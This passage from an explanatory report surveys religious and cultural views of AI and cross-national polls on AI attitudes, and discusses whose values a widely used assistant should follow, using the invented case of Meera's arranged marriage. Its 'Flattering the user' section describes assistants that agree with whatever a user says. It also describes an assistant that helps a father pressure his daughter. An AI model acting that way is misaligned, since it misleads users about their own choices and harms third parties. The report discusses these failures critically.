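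The Dajjal is a strange example for this purpose, because Muslim tradition describes him as one of the worst trials humanity will face, and many Muslims pray for protection from him. Believers may trust that God will defeat him, but that trust gives them no reason to create a similar threat. Younas also mentions dinosaurs, to show that powerful forms of life can come and go without a moral catastrophe, but their extinction is not an encouraging example for people who want humanity to survive.

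The argument also conflicts with Geraci's view that Christian stories about the end of the world helped to produce apocalyptic ideas about AI. Younas thinks Islamic stories about the end of the world offer a calmer view, but the two religions' stories are similar, and the Dajjal closely resembles the Christian Antichrist. If similar stories can explain both alarm and calm, both explanations are weak without evidence about what Christians and Muslims think of AI.

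Other people have drawn different conclusions from Islam. MacDorman and colleagues mention an Arab journalist who called the creation of robots a "God-crushing act", arguing that only God may make beings like humans. Saudi Arabia, which presents itself as a guardian of Islam, still honoured the robot Sophia.

### Indigenous ideas of kinship

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by Jason Edward Lewis, came out of two workshops in Hawaii in 2019. Participants belonged to communities in Australia, New Zealand, North America and the Pacific. Their recommendations include designing systems in partnership with a particular community and leaving that community in control of its data.

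Some contributors ask whether people should treat AI systems as relatives, with obligations on both sides. The artist Suzanne Kite uses the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge as a model for building a computer ethically. Just as a lodge builder considers where the stones come from and what people owe in return, a computer builder has to consider the same for the metals. This approach includes the effects of mining and waste, which most discussions of superintelligence leave out.

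Lewis and three co-authors developed the idea of kinship in an earlier essay, *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018). They wrote it in response to a manifesto against the singularity by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, so they had superintelligence in mind. They ask how humans and machines can live together well rather than who will control whom. Their approach is hopeful, but kinship places obligations on both parties, and nothing in the essay guarantees that a machine would meet its obligations.

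### Who speaks for a tradition?

Writers who describe "the African view" or "the Japanese attitude" risk essentialism, which means treating a culture as one fixed thing. The risk is greatest when they describe millions of people in a few lines. Younas says that cultures change and learn from one another, but covers Islamic, Confucian, Indigenous American and African thought in a single paragraph. MacDorman and colleagues contrast Western and Japanese philosophy at length, though they warn that modern education makes it easy to overstate such differences.

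People within a tradition also disagree. Birhane describes a 2019 technology conference in Morocco where African leaders were eager for the latest AI and showed little interest in its harms. A foreign reader who takes Birhane's criticism as the African view would overlook most of the people at that conference. The Indigenous position paper handles this problem better than most, because its contributors state that they don't speak with one voice.

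Gray summarises work by Jennifer Robertson, Selma Šabanović and Mateja Kovacic that shows how Japan's government, companies and researchers have helped to create the image of a nation that loves robots. The image helps them sell robots and attract research money. Gray thinks it is more than publicity, because people who believe it also act on it. For example, a volunteer network called Robot Friendly gives shops a blue sticker to show that customers may bring their robots inside.

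White and Katsuno want researchers to keep using the idea of culture, but in ways that leave room for variety within a country. This also makes claims about culture easier to test. Researchers can compare people in the same country who hold different beliefs, as the study of moral care for robots did, or people of different backgrounds who live in the same place, like the students in Canada. If the supposed effect of culture disappears in such comparisons, it probably had another cause, such as wages or government policy.

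Evidence that Shinto affects Japanese robot design has to come from what engineers build. If it does have an effect, teams that take Shinto seriously should design robots differently from teams that don't, given the same budget and customers. Interviews alone can't settle this, because an engineer may choose a design for commercial reasons and mention Shinto only afterwards. Records of design meetings held before the product's launch would be more convincing.

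Even good evidence about attitudes to robots may not apply to superintelligence. The Japanese studies covered robots and chatbots that people might talk to, live with or care for. Someone happy to take a LOVOT companion robot shopping could still fear a machine able to outwit every government.

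## What do people in different countries expect and want from AI?

In most countries, people feel both hope and worry about AI. Worry is especially common in the United States, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and less common in some Asian countries. The large international surveys mostly cover jobs and daily life, so they provide little evidence of what people think of superintelligence.

### How worried are people?

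*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in most rich countries and face to face in most others, and asked 5,023 Americans the same question in June. The table gives percentages for eight countries. "No answer" is the remainder after rounding.

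| Country | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 | 47 | 44 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 36 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 | 41 | 57 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 | 53 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 46 |
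| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 | 21 | 55 |

South Korea is the only one of the eight countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. India's level of concern is low partly because a quarter of respondents gave no answer. Only 46% of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

Pew asked again in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results for 37 countries. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people from February to June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). Герцен reports that the share who were mainly concerned had risen slightly, to 52% in both the United States and Brazil. Excitement outweighed concern only in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

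People were more pessimistic about jobs. In South Korea, 76% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, as did 71% of Americans and 61% of Britons. Nigeria was the only country where slightly more people expected a gain (27%) than a loss (26%). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) ranks the United States third most pessimistic on this question. Americans have quickly become more pessimistic. In 2024, 64% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

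South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), but they are among the least worried about AI in daily life. They may think AI will be useful to them personally but bad for the labour market. Workers in Western countries make a similar distinction. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 45–66% of people in each country expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16–27% of workers worried about their current job.

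### Why surveys seem to contradict each other

Five days after Pew published its 2026 results, Gallup published results that appear to show the opposite. In 34 of 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

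Much of the disagreement between surveys probably comes from their questions. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2025 the medians across countries were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. In a country with these figures, optimists would outnumber pessimists only if more than seven in ten of the middle group chose optimism when made to pick a side. A question about general feelings might well produce that result, since someone can like using AI and still be uneasy about its spread.

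Ipsos, a French polling company, asks people separately whether AI makes them excited and whether it makes them nervous. For its 2025 AI Monitor, it surveyed about 23,000 adults in 30 countries in March and April of that year. On average, 52% said that products and services using AI made them excited and 53% said they made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have said both.

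Ipsos also surveys China, which is not among Pew's 25 countries. In its 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 80% of Indonesians and 39% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that agreement with this view rose in many countries, but not all, between 2022 and 2025.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). It found that 66% of people used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust it and 70% thought regulation was needed (The New Times, *Global study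 reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). People act as if they trust AI more than they say they do, since 66% relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

Attitudes also depend on the particular use of AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, use the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes put the same questions to about 42,000 adults in 29 countries between late 2022 and early 2026. The institutes asked people:

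- how worried they were that AI and other machines would replace people in many jobs within ten years
- how comfortable they would feel riding in a driverless car
- how comfortable they would feel if a robot operated on them

About 60% were worried about jobs, ranging from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, with the United States at 68%. 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half with robotic surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than average with both. Concern was highest in the Philippines on all three questions, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of Asian optimism.

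### Almost nobody asks about superintelligence

None of these published results is about superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction. Good cross-national evidence on these subjects is very scarce. Pollsters have asked Americans about superintelligence several times, but those polls can't show whether Indians or Nigerians agree.

People's opinions of AI in daily life are a poor guide to their views on superintelligence. Someone in Seoul who likes translation software may want governments to ban machines more intelligent than people, while someone in Ohio who dislikes chatbots may see no need for a ban because they think superintelligence is science fiction. GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an international poll by the research company Public First, concludes that people have moved from debating whether AI matters to debating how much power it will have. A survey could measure that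 debate directly by asking how likely people think it is that machines will escape human control, how bad that would be, and what governments should do about it.

The wording would need care because, as the Chinese debate shows, "superintelligence" can imply a conscious being to one reader and just a very capable program to another. It would be better to leave out the label and describe the machine plainly, for example as one that does every kind of mental work better than any person.

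### The Moral Machine experiment

Researchers have more evidence on what people want machines to value in one narrow case, a car crash that will kill someone. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment* in *Nature*, based on a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Jin and colleagues later compared language models with these human answers.

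Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed. If it stayed on course, one group would die; if it swerved, another would. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred and moved on to the next dilemma, with 13 in a session. The website varied nine things:

- whether the car had to swerve
- whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
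- how many would die
- whether they were humans or pets
- their sex, age, fitness and social status

The researchers then calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of survival. For age, they subtracted the probability of sparing older people from the probability of sparing younger ones:

Δ*P* = *P*(spare the young) − *P*(spare the old) = 0.49

Assuming one of the two groups always survives, visitors spared the young about three times in four. Their other strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

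Awad and colleagues described each of 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by nine such figures. A program then repeatedly merged the countries or groups with the most similar figures, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one contains much of Latin America, along with France and some territories linked to it.

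Visitors in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one and cared more about sparing women. Preferences differed mainly in strength, since the preference for sparing more lives was widespread. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

#### A volunteer sample and a forced choice

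The visitors were volunteers, mostly men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and people without internet access were excluded. The averages are very precise because they come from forty million decisions, but the sample isn't representative of the general population. If young people prefer to spare the young, for example, the figure of 0.49 will be too high. Comparisons between countries are somewhat safer if the same kind of person visited everywhere, but a volunteer in Pakistan probably differs more from the average Pakistani than a volunteer in Sweden does from the average Swede.

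The dilemmas are also artificial. A real car can rarely predict for certain who will die, and it can't detect whether a pedestrian is a doctor. Engineers would usually do better to make it brake earlier. The website didn't let people refuse the comparison. In a later study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat people equally, and most participants chose it over favouring people by age, sex or status. GPT-4o also mostly stated no preference between the lives of people from different countries when researchers gave it that option.

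This objection is more serious for some findings than others. A car that must hit either one person or five can't avoid the choice, so the preference for saving more lives is useful to an engineer. A preference for saving executives over homeless people may exist only because participants had to choose on the website. The experiment shows which way people lean when they have to choose, and that this varies between countries, but many people would rather the machine didn't make such distinctions at all.

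### Control or connection

Xiao Ge and colleagues asked what people want from more ordinary machines in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, presented at a computing conference in 2024. They start by distinguishing independent from interdependent views of the self, as Lu and colleagues also did in their tests of GPT and ERNIE. People with an independent view tend to see their surroundings as something to act on, so they should want AI to be a tool under their control. People with an interdependent view should be more willing to let AI influence them and more interested in a connection with it.

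In one study, European American, African American and Chinese adults imagined their ideal AI in various roles, such as managing a home. Compared with European Americans, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control the AI and more important to connect with it. They were also more likely to want AI that could influence people. African Americans resembled the European Americans in some respects and the Chinese respondents in others.

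The African American results are the most informative part of the study. A comparison between China and the United States alone can't separate views of the self from other differences between the countries, such as the apps people use and what newspapers print. Two groups of Americans have much more in common, although they still differ in income and in how institutions have treated them.

Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They surveyed only hundreds of people and asked about imaginary products. "Control" can mean either choosing when the heating comes on or being able to shut down a dangerous machine. Someone who cares little about the first may care a great deal about the second, so the study doesn't show that Chinese people would accept an AI that nobody could stop.

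### Why might parts of Asia be more optimistic?

Optimism about AI in Asia predates chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, which surveyed 20 publics in 2019 and 2020, majorities in most of the Asian publics said AI was good for society. But "Asia" may be the wrong category, since Filipinos are very worried about AI, while Nigerians and Israelis are fairly relaxed. Western countries differ too. YouGov found more negative views in English-speaking countries than in western Europe, and in Pew's 2025 survey Germans were about as worried as Japanese people. Asking why Americans and Australians are so anxious may be as useful as asking why many Asians are optimistic.

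#### Economic growth

People who have seen new technology and higher living standards arrive together may expect the same from AI. Ipsos concludes that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks", and Pew's 2026 report finds that concern is especially common in high-income countries. Public First's poll found the most positive views in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

Japan is a problem for this explanation because its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s. South Korea did grow rapidly, but South Koreans expect AI to eliminate jobs and increase inequality, so their calm can't come from faith in its economic benefits. Growth may matter more in India or Vietnam. To test this, researchers would have to separate the effects of a country's income from those of its recent growth, because poor countries often grow faster than rich ones.

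#### Trust in government

People who trust their government to control a technology have less reason to fear it. In India, for example, 89% trust their country to regulate AI and only 19% are mainly concerned about it. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the correlation between trust and concern is −0.51, which weakens to −0.42 without India.

The exceptions are large. Australians trust their country far more than the Japanese do (65% vs. 41%), but are also far more worried about AI (49% vs. 28%). Within 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their government more than people who were mainly concerned. This supports the explanation, but people may instead trust officials to handle AI because they already see little danger in it.

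#### Age

In most countries, older people worry more about AI than younger people do. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. A young population could therefore make a country look optimistic, which may help explain Nigeria's apparent optimism.

Age can't explain the difference between Japan and the United States. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, and 38% of its over-50s were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 47% of Americans under 35. The gap between generations may be narrowing. In 2026, young people accounted for the recent growth in concern, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

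#### Exposure to AI

Among individuals, familiarity with AI seems to be reassuring. Of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But countries where more people have heard a lot about AI tend to be more worried, though the correlation across the 25 countries is weak (0.36) and could be due to chance.

Both can be true because the countries where people hear most about AI are mostly rich, and something else about rich countries may make people anxious. News about AI can also be alarming, so people can hear a lot about it without using it happily. AI use is now so common that whether people have used it can't explain much. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, over half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year.

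#### Cultural tradition

People in Japan and South Korea are comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgeons. Local traditions may have made them friendlier to machines, but their comfort could also come from living in countries with good hospitals and many industrial robots. Most of these surveys didn't measure tradition, so it would be guesswork to assume that tradition accounts for whatever the other explanations don't.

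The ISSP data do limit how much any national characteristic can explain. Bautista and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in attitudes lies between countries. For answers with two categories, such as worried or not, the usual formula is:

share = *s*² / (*s*² + π²/3)

Here *s* is the spread between countries on a logistic scale, and π²/3 represents the differences between people within a country. Only 5–7% of the variation was between countries. At 6%, *s* is about 0.46, so if 60% of people are worried in the average country, a typical country lies between about 49% and 70%. Nations therefore differ noticeably, but nationality is still a very weak predictor of a person's opinion. Differences between countries in culture, growth and government can together explain no more than this small part of the variation.

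### How samples and rating scales can create differences

Ipsos mostly interviews people online. It warns that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. The distortion is smaller in the United States and Germany, where nearly everyone is online.

Unrepresentative online samples can distort survey results a lot. Suppose 20% of a country's adults are educated city dwellers, and 70% of them are excited about AI, compared with 40% of other adults. The true national figure is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%. If city dwellers make up 80% of an online sample, the survey result will be 64%. A pollster who corrects for age and sex but not for education or place will still be far off, and the country will look much more enthusiastic than a rich country whose true figure is also 46%.

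In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and an online poll would miss many of them. Brazil was among the most positive countries in Public First's poll but among the most worried in Pew's, which interviewed Brazilians face to face in 2025. The different samples may explain this, but the questions also differed. Public First asked about AI's effect on society, while Pew asked about AI in daily life.

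#### Habits in answering

People also use rating scales differently. Psychologists have often found that Japanese and Chinese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do, and the ends less. The ISSP asked about driverless cars on a scale from 0 to 10, and Bautista and colleagues counted answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. If everyone in one country answers 4, while in another half answer 1 and half answer 7, both countries average 4, but the share counted as uncomfortable is zero in the first and 50% in the second. A tendency to choose the middle of the scale could partly explain why Japan appears comfortable with driverless cars.

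Pew's figures allow a rough check, because its middle answer was "equally concerned and excited". Leaving out everyone who chose it or didn't answer gives the following result:

| Country | Mainly concerned, as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|
| United States | 83% |
| Brazil | 83% |
| Britain | 75% |
| Japan | 64% |
| Germany | 63% |
| Nigeria | 55% |
| India | 54% |
| South Korea | 42% |

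The gap between the United States and Japan shrinks only from 22 points to 19, so a preference for the middle answer doesn't explain most of it. India's result changes more, since its people look unworried in the first table but are almost evenly divided here. The check is imperfect because many people who chose the middle answer probably did so because they are ambivalent, not out of habit.

Another habit is agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. This affects surveys like the one by Ipsos, which asks whether people agree that AI makes them excited and, separately, that it makes them nervous. If a habit of agreeing adds 15 points to both answers in one country, its people will look both more excited and more nervous than they are. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the 15 points, but they remain in any headline that reports only the excitement.

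### What would a better survey need?

A survey that could separate these explanations would choose people at random from the whole population, including those who are offline, and interview them the same way in every country. It would also have to include China, where independent pollsters find it difficult to work. China is at the centre of most claims about Asian optimism, but the evidence on Chinese opinion comes largely from online panels.

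Researchers can correct for differences in how people use rating scales with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom every respondent rates on the same scale. One might describe Mina, who uses AI at work and sometimes wonders whether it will replace her. If Japanese respondents rate Mina's worry at 5 out of 10 and Americans rate it at 8, then a Japanese person who rates their own worry at 5 and an American who rates theirs at 8 are probably about equally worried.

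Adding more countries won't by itself separate the explanations, because growth, age, trust and tradition vary together, and even 37 countries are few for telling them apart. The survey would need to record each person's age, education, use of AI, trust in government, religious practice and whether their family's living standard has risen. Researchers could then compare people in the same country who differ in only one or two of these. They could also study migrants. If Koreans who grew up in Australia worry about AI as much as other Australians, the cause is more likely to be something in Australia than something Korean families pass on.

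Following the same people over several years would be most useful for testing whether trust in government affects worry about AI, because trust can change faster than traditions do. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party have more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI. When a different party wins an election, its supporters should gain trust and the losing party's supporters should lose it. If worry about AI then falls among the winning party's supporters and rises among the losing party's, low trust is probably one of its causes.

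## Whose values should a widely used AI system follow?

Surveys can show what people think, but a developer still has to decide what an assistant should do when its users disagree. The assistant could apply one standard based on human rights to everyone, follow the majority view in the user's country, follow the user's own stated values, or set out the range of reasonable views.

The differences are easiest to see in an invented case. Meera is 26 and lives in Lucknow. Her parents have chosen a man for her to marry. She has met him twice and quite likes him, and she asks an AI assistant whether she should say yes.

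| Policy | What the assistant tells Meera |
|---|---|
| One standard based on human rights | The decision is hers. An arranged marriage is fine if she freely agrees to it, but nobody may force her. Has anyone threatened her, or could she refuse safely? |
| Majority view of her country | Most people in India marry someone their family helped to choose. Unless she has a serious objection, she should trust her parents and accept. |
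| Her own stated values | What matters most to her? If it is her parents' approval, she should probably accept. If it is choosing for herself, she should wait or refuse. |
| Range of reasonable views | Some people would accept, some would ask for a few months to get to know him, and some would marry only a person they had found themselves. Each has good reasons, which the assistant explains without recommending any. |

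The human-rights answer is compatible with arranged marriage. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses, regardless of who introduced them. But requiring consent hardly helps Meera decide whether to say yes, since she already knows that the choice is hers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect people's different values. It uses *x* for a question and *y* for a possible answer.

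- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives every reasonable answer to *x*. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive evidence, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model receives *x* together with an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects *a*.
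- **Distributional pluralism.** The model is as likely to give answer *y* as the members of a chosen population are.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of Indians would advise Meera to accept, 20% to wait and 10% to refuse, and that a hundred women in her position ask the same question. An Overton-pluralistic assistant gives each woman all three answers. An assistant steered towards India's majority view tells all hundred to accept. A distributionally pluralistic assistant tells about 70 to accept, 20 to wait and 10 to refuse, so the advice each woman gets depends on chance. That would be a bad way to advise anyone, but researchers need this behaviour from a model that stands in for survey respondents, which is the use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind.

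*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation as steerable pluralism. A system that follows the majority of Meera's country is therefore the same kind of system as one that follows Meera herself, and they differ only in whose values the developer or user gives them.

The human-rights standard fits into this scheme as a limit that a developer can combine with any of the three kinds of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues allow a developer to rule out some answers as unreasonable, however popular, and to refuse to steer a model towards some attributes, such as hatred of a group.

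The definitions leave open who the relevant population is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whether success is defined by the judgements of everyone together, of a country or region, or of a smaller group. For Meera, the relevant population could be Indians, women in their twenties, or her religious community, and these groups may well disagree. The choice matters because, in the Ghent study of European countries, social characteristics such as education and religion explained roughly as much of people's closeness to a model as nationality did.

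### Does disagreement make every culture right?

Marriage customs differ between societies, but this doesn't show that no custom can be better than another. In the 1850s, doctors disagreed about what caused cholera, and most of them were wrong. To show that each culture is right, one would need a separate argument that its beliefs are true, beyond the fact that people hold them.

Moral relativists think an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some society, and that there is no further standard for judging between societies. They point out that evidence eventually ended the dispute about cholera, whereas two people can agree on every fact about Meera's suitor and still disagree about how much she owes her parents.

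Relativism is less useful to a developer than it looks. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that it doesn't support tolerance. If "right" means right by a society's own standards, a company whose society approves of spreading its values does nothing wrong by spreading them. Simple versions also make reformers wrong by definition. An Indian woman who campaigned against forced marriage when most of her neighbours accepted it would have been mistaken until she had persuaded enough of them. More careful relativists reply that societies contain several standards, and that reformers appeal to some against others. But then an assistant can no longer work out what to say from "the standards of Meera's society".

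Universalists think some moral claims hold for everyone, whether or not a society accepts them. A good candidate is the claim that nobody may force another person to marry. Universalists don't have to think that everyone should live the same way, or that the West knew the truth first. English courts, for example, did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. The hard part is telling a universal truth from a local habit that feels like one.

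The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is mixed evidence of agreement. In 1948, 48 of the 58 members of the United Nations voted for it and none voted against. But Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the article on marriage, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

Defenders of an overlapping consensus try to avoid deciding which morality is true. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how people with different religions and philosophies could share fair political institutions. People can support the same principle for different reasons, without having to convert one another. A liberal opposes forced marriage because adults should run their own lives. A Muslim scholar may cite the Prophet's instruction to ask a woman for her consent, and a Hindu father may think that an unwilling bride makes an unhappy household.

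The philosopher Iason Gabriel has applied similar reasoning to AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. They should do this through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

A consensus of this kind protects Meera from being forced into marriage, but it is too limited to help her decide whom to marry. It also depends on whose disagreement counts. If a group accepts forced marriage, a defender of the consensus has to call that group unreasonable, which looks a lot like universalism. People can also agree on something that is wrong, as many societies did when they accepted slavery.

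### What can go wrong with each policy

#### Imposing foreign norms

Critics of a universal standard worry less about the text of the Declaration than about who applies it. A model trained by a Californian company may treat Meera's respect for her parents as a sign of pressure, keep asking whether she is really free, and suggest a helpline. Her parents would have reason to feel insulted, and people in Lucknow cannot vote on who runs the company. The choice of document also matters. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights lists duties as well as rights, including a duty to respect one's parents at all times, and an assistant that followed it might give her parents' wishes more weight.

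This is a good argument for keeping the standard short and narrow, but a weaker argument for having no standard. Human rights are not simply an import in India, because an Indian delegate, Hansa Mehta, helped draft the Declaration. She is the reason its first article begins with "all human beings" instead of "all men".

#### Entrenching the majority

A policy of following national opinion can harm people the majority is wrong about, even if it looks respectful. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports World Values Survey figures in which 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. An assistant that matched national opinion would tell a beaten woman in Dushanbe that her husband might have been justified. It could treat a gay teenager or a member of a religious minority just as badly.

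Such an assistant might also slow changes in opinion, such as Kenyans' growing acceptance of divorce since 2013. If millions of Kenyans had spent those years hearing the majority view of 2013 from an assistant, fewer might have changed their minds. Meera does need to know what people around her expect, because she will have to live with their reactions. But the assistant can tell her that without adopting their opinion.

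#### Flattering the user

An assistant that follows the user's values can end up agreeing with whatever Meera says, even if this approach seems to respect her most. She may say that independence matters most because she has just quarrelled with her mother, or that obedience does because she has learned since childhood that good daughters don't object, and the assistant will agree either way. Philosophers such as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have long warned that people with few options learn to want little.

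There is some evidence that assistants strengthen people's opinions. In the Global Dialogues, a repeated international survey, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. These are people's own reports, and some may have felt more certain because the assistant gave them better evidence. Still, about nine times as many people felt more certain as felt less certain, which suggests that assistants may be rather agreeable.

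The advice also affects people other than the user. Suppose Meera's father asks the same assistant how to get his daughter to agree. His stated values are family honour and obedience, so an assistant that follows them will help him pressure her. This policy can't protect Meera from her father without some rule that comes from neither of them.

#### Saying nothing useful

Meera knows that some women accept such matches and others don't, so an assistant that sets out the range of views may tell her nothing new. If her brothers have threatened her, a balanced survey of opinion would be negligent. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, but add that language models are bad at this.

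Developers can produce answers that include several perspectives more easily than they once could. One earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give such answers by itself.

#### Combining the policies

A sensible assistant would probably mix these policies. It would first make sure that Meera can refuse. Then it would ask what she wants from a marriage, tell her how others in her position have reasoned, and point out anything she seems to have overlooked, such as whether the man expects her to give up her job. Anthropic and OpenAI already call for a similar mix of balance and fixed limits in their published documents. People still disagree about what those limits should be and who should set them.

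### Do less Western models endorse fewer human rights?

If Western models' answers were also the most consistent with human rights, making models less Western would risk more violations. Zhou and colleagues looked for this trade-off in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. They gave the models questions from the World Values Survey. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of regional charters for Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. When the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, they found that the judges were right on about 91% of them.

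The second column of the table shows how strongly a model's closeness to a country depends on whether the country is Western, with 0 meaning no connection. The other columns show the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

| Model | Western lean | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, Southeast Asian declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
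| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 has the strongest Western lean, yet it did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration and worst on the Southeast Asian declaration. Across the five models, the correlation between Western lean and violations of the Universal Declaration is −0.59, but with so few models it would need to be about −0.88 to be statistically significant. GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5, which may explain its low violation rate better than its values do.

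Some of the answers marked as violations describe what happens without approving of it. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, and the judges marked this as a violation of political rights. Other examples are real failures. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

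The human data are stronger evidence for the trade-off than the model results, since survey answers that conflict with the Declaration were more common in less WEIRD countries. A model trained to match those countries on every question would reproduce these answers too. But developers don't have to match every question. A model could learn how Indian families make decisions, what a dowry dispute involves and why a cousin's opinion matters, and still reject violence against wives.

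### How a single default changes people's writing

An assistant can spread one culture's habits without giving any moral advice. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, picked at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each with a keypress.

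Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the Indian and American texts were. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Part of this increase reflects everyone using the same tool, because texts also became more alike within each country. To see which country's writing shifted more, they compared people who used the suggestions with people from the other country who didn't. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards American writing done without them more than they moved American writing towards its Indian equivalent, although both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations).

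The accuracy of a program that guessed the writer's country also fell, from 90.6% to 83.5% on all the texts. On the emails alone, which mention no festivals or dishes that could reveal the country, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%.

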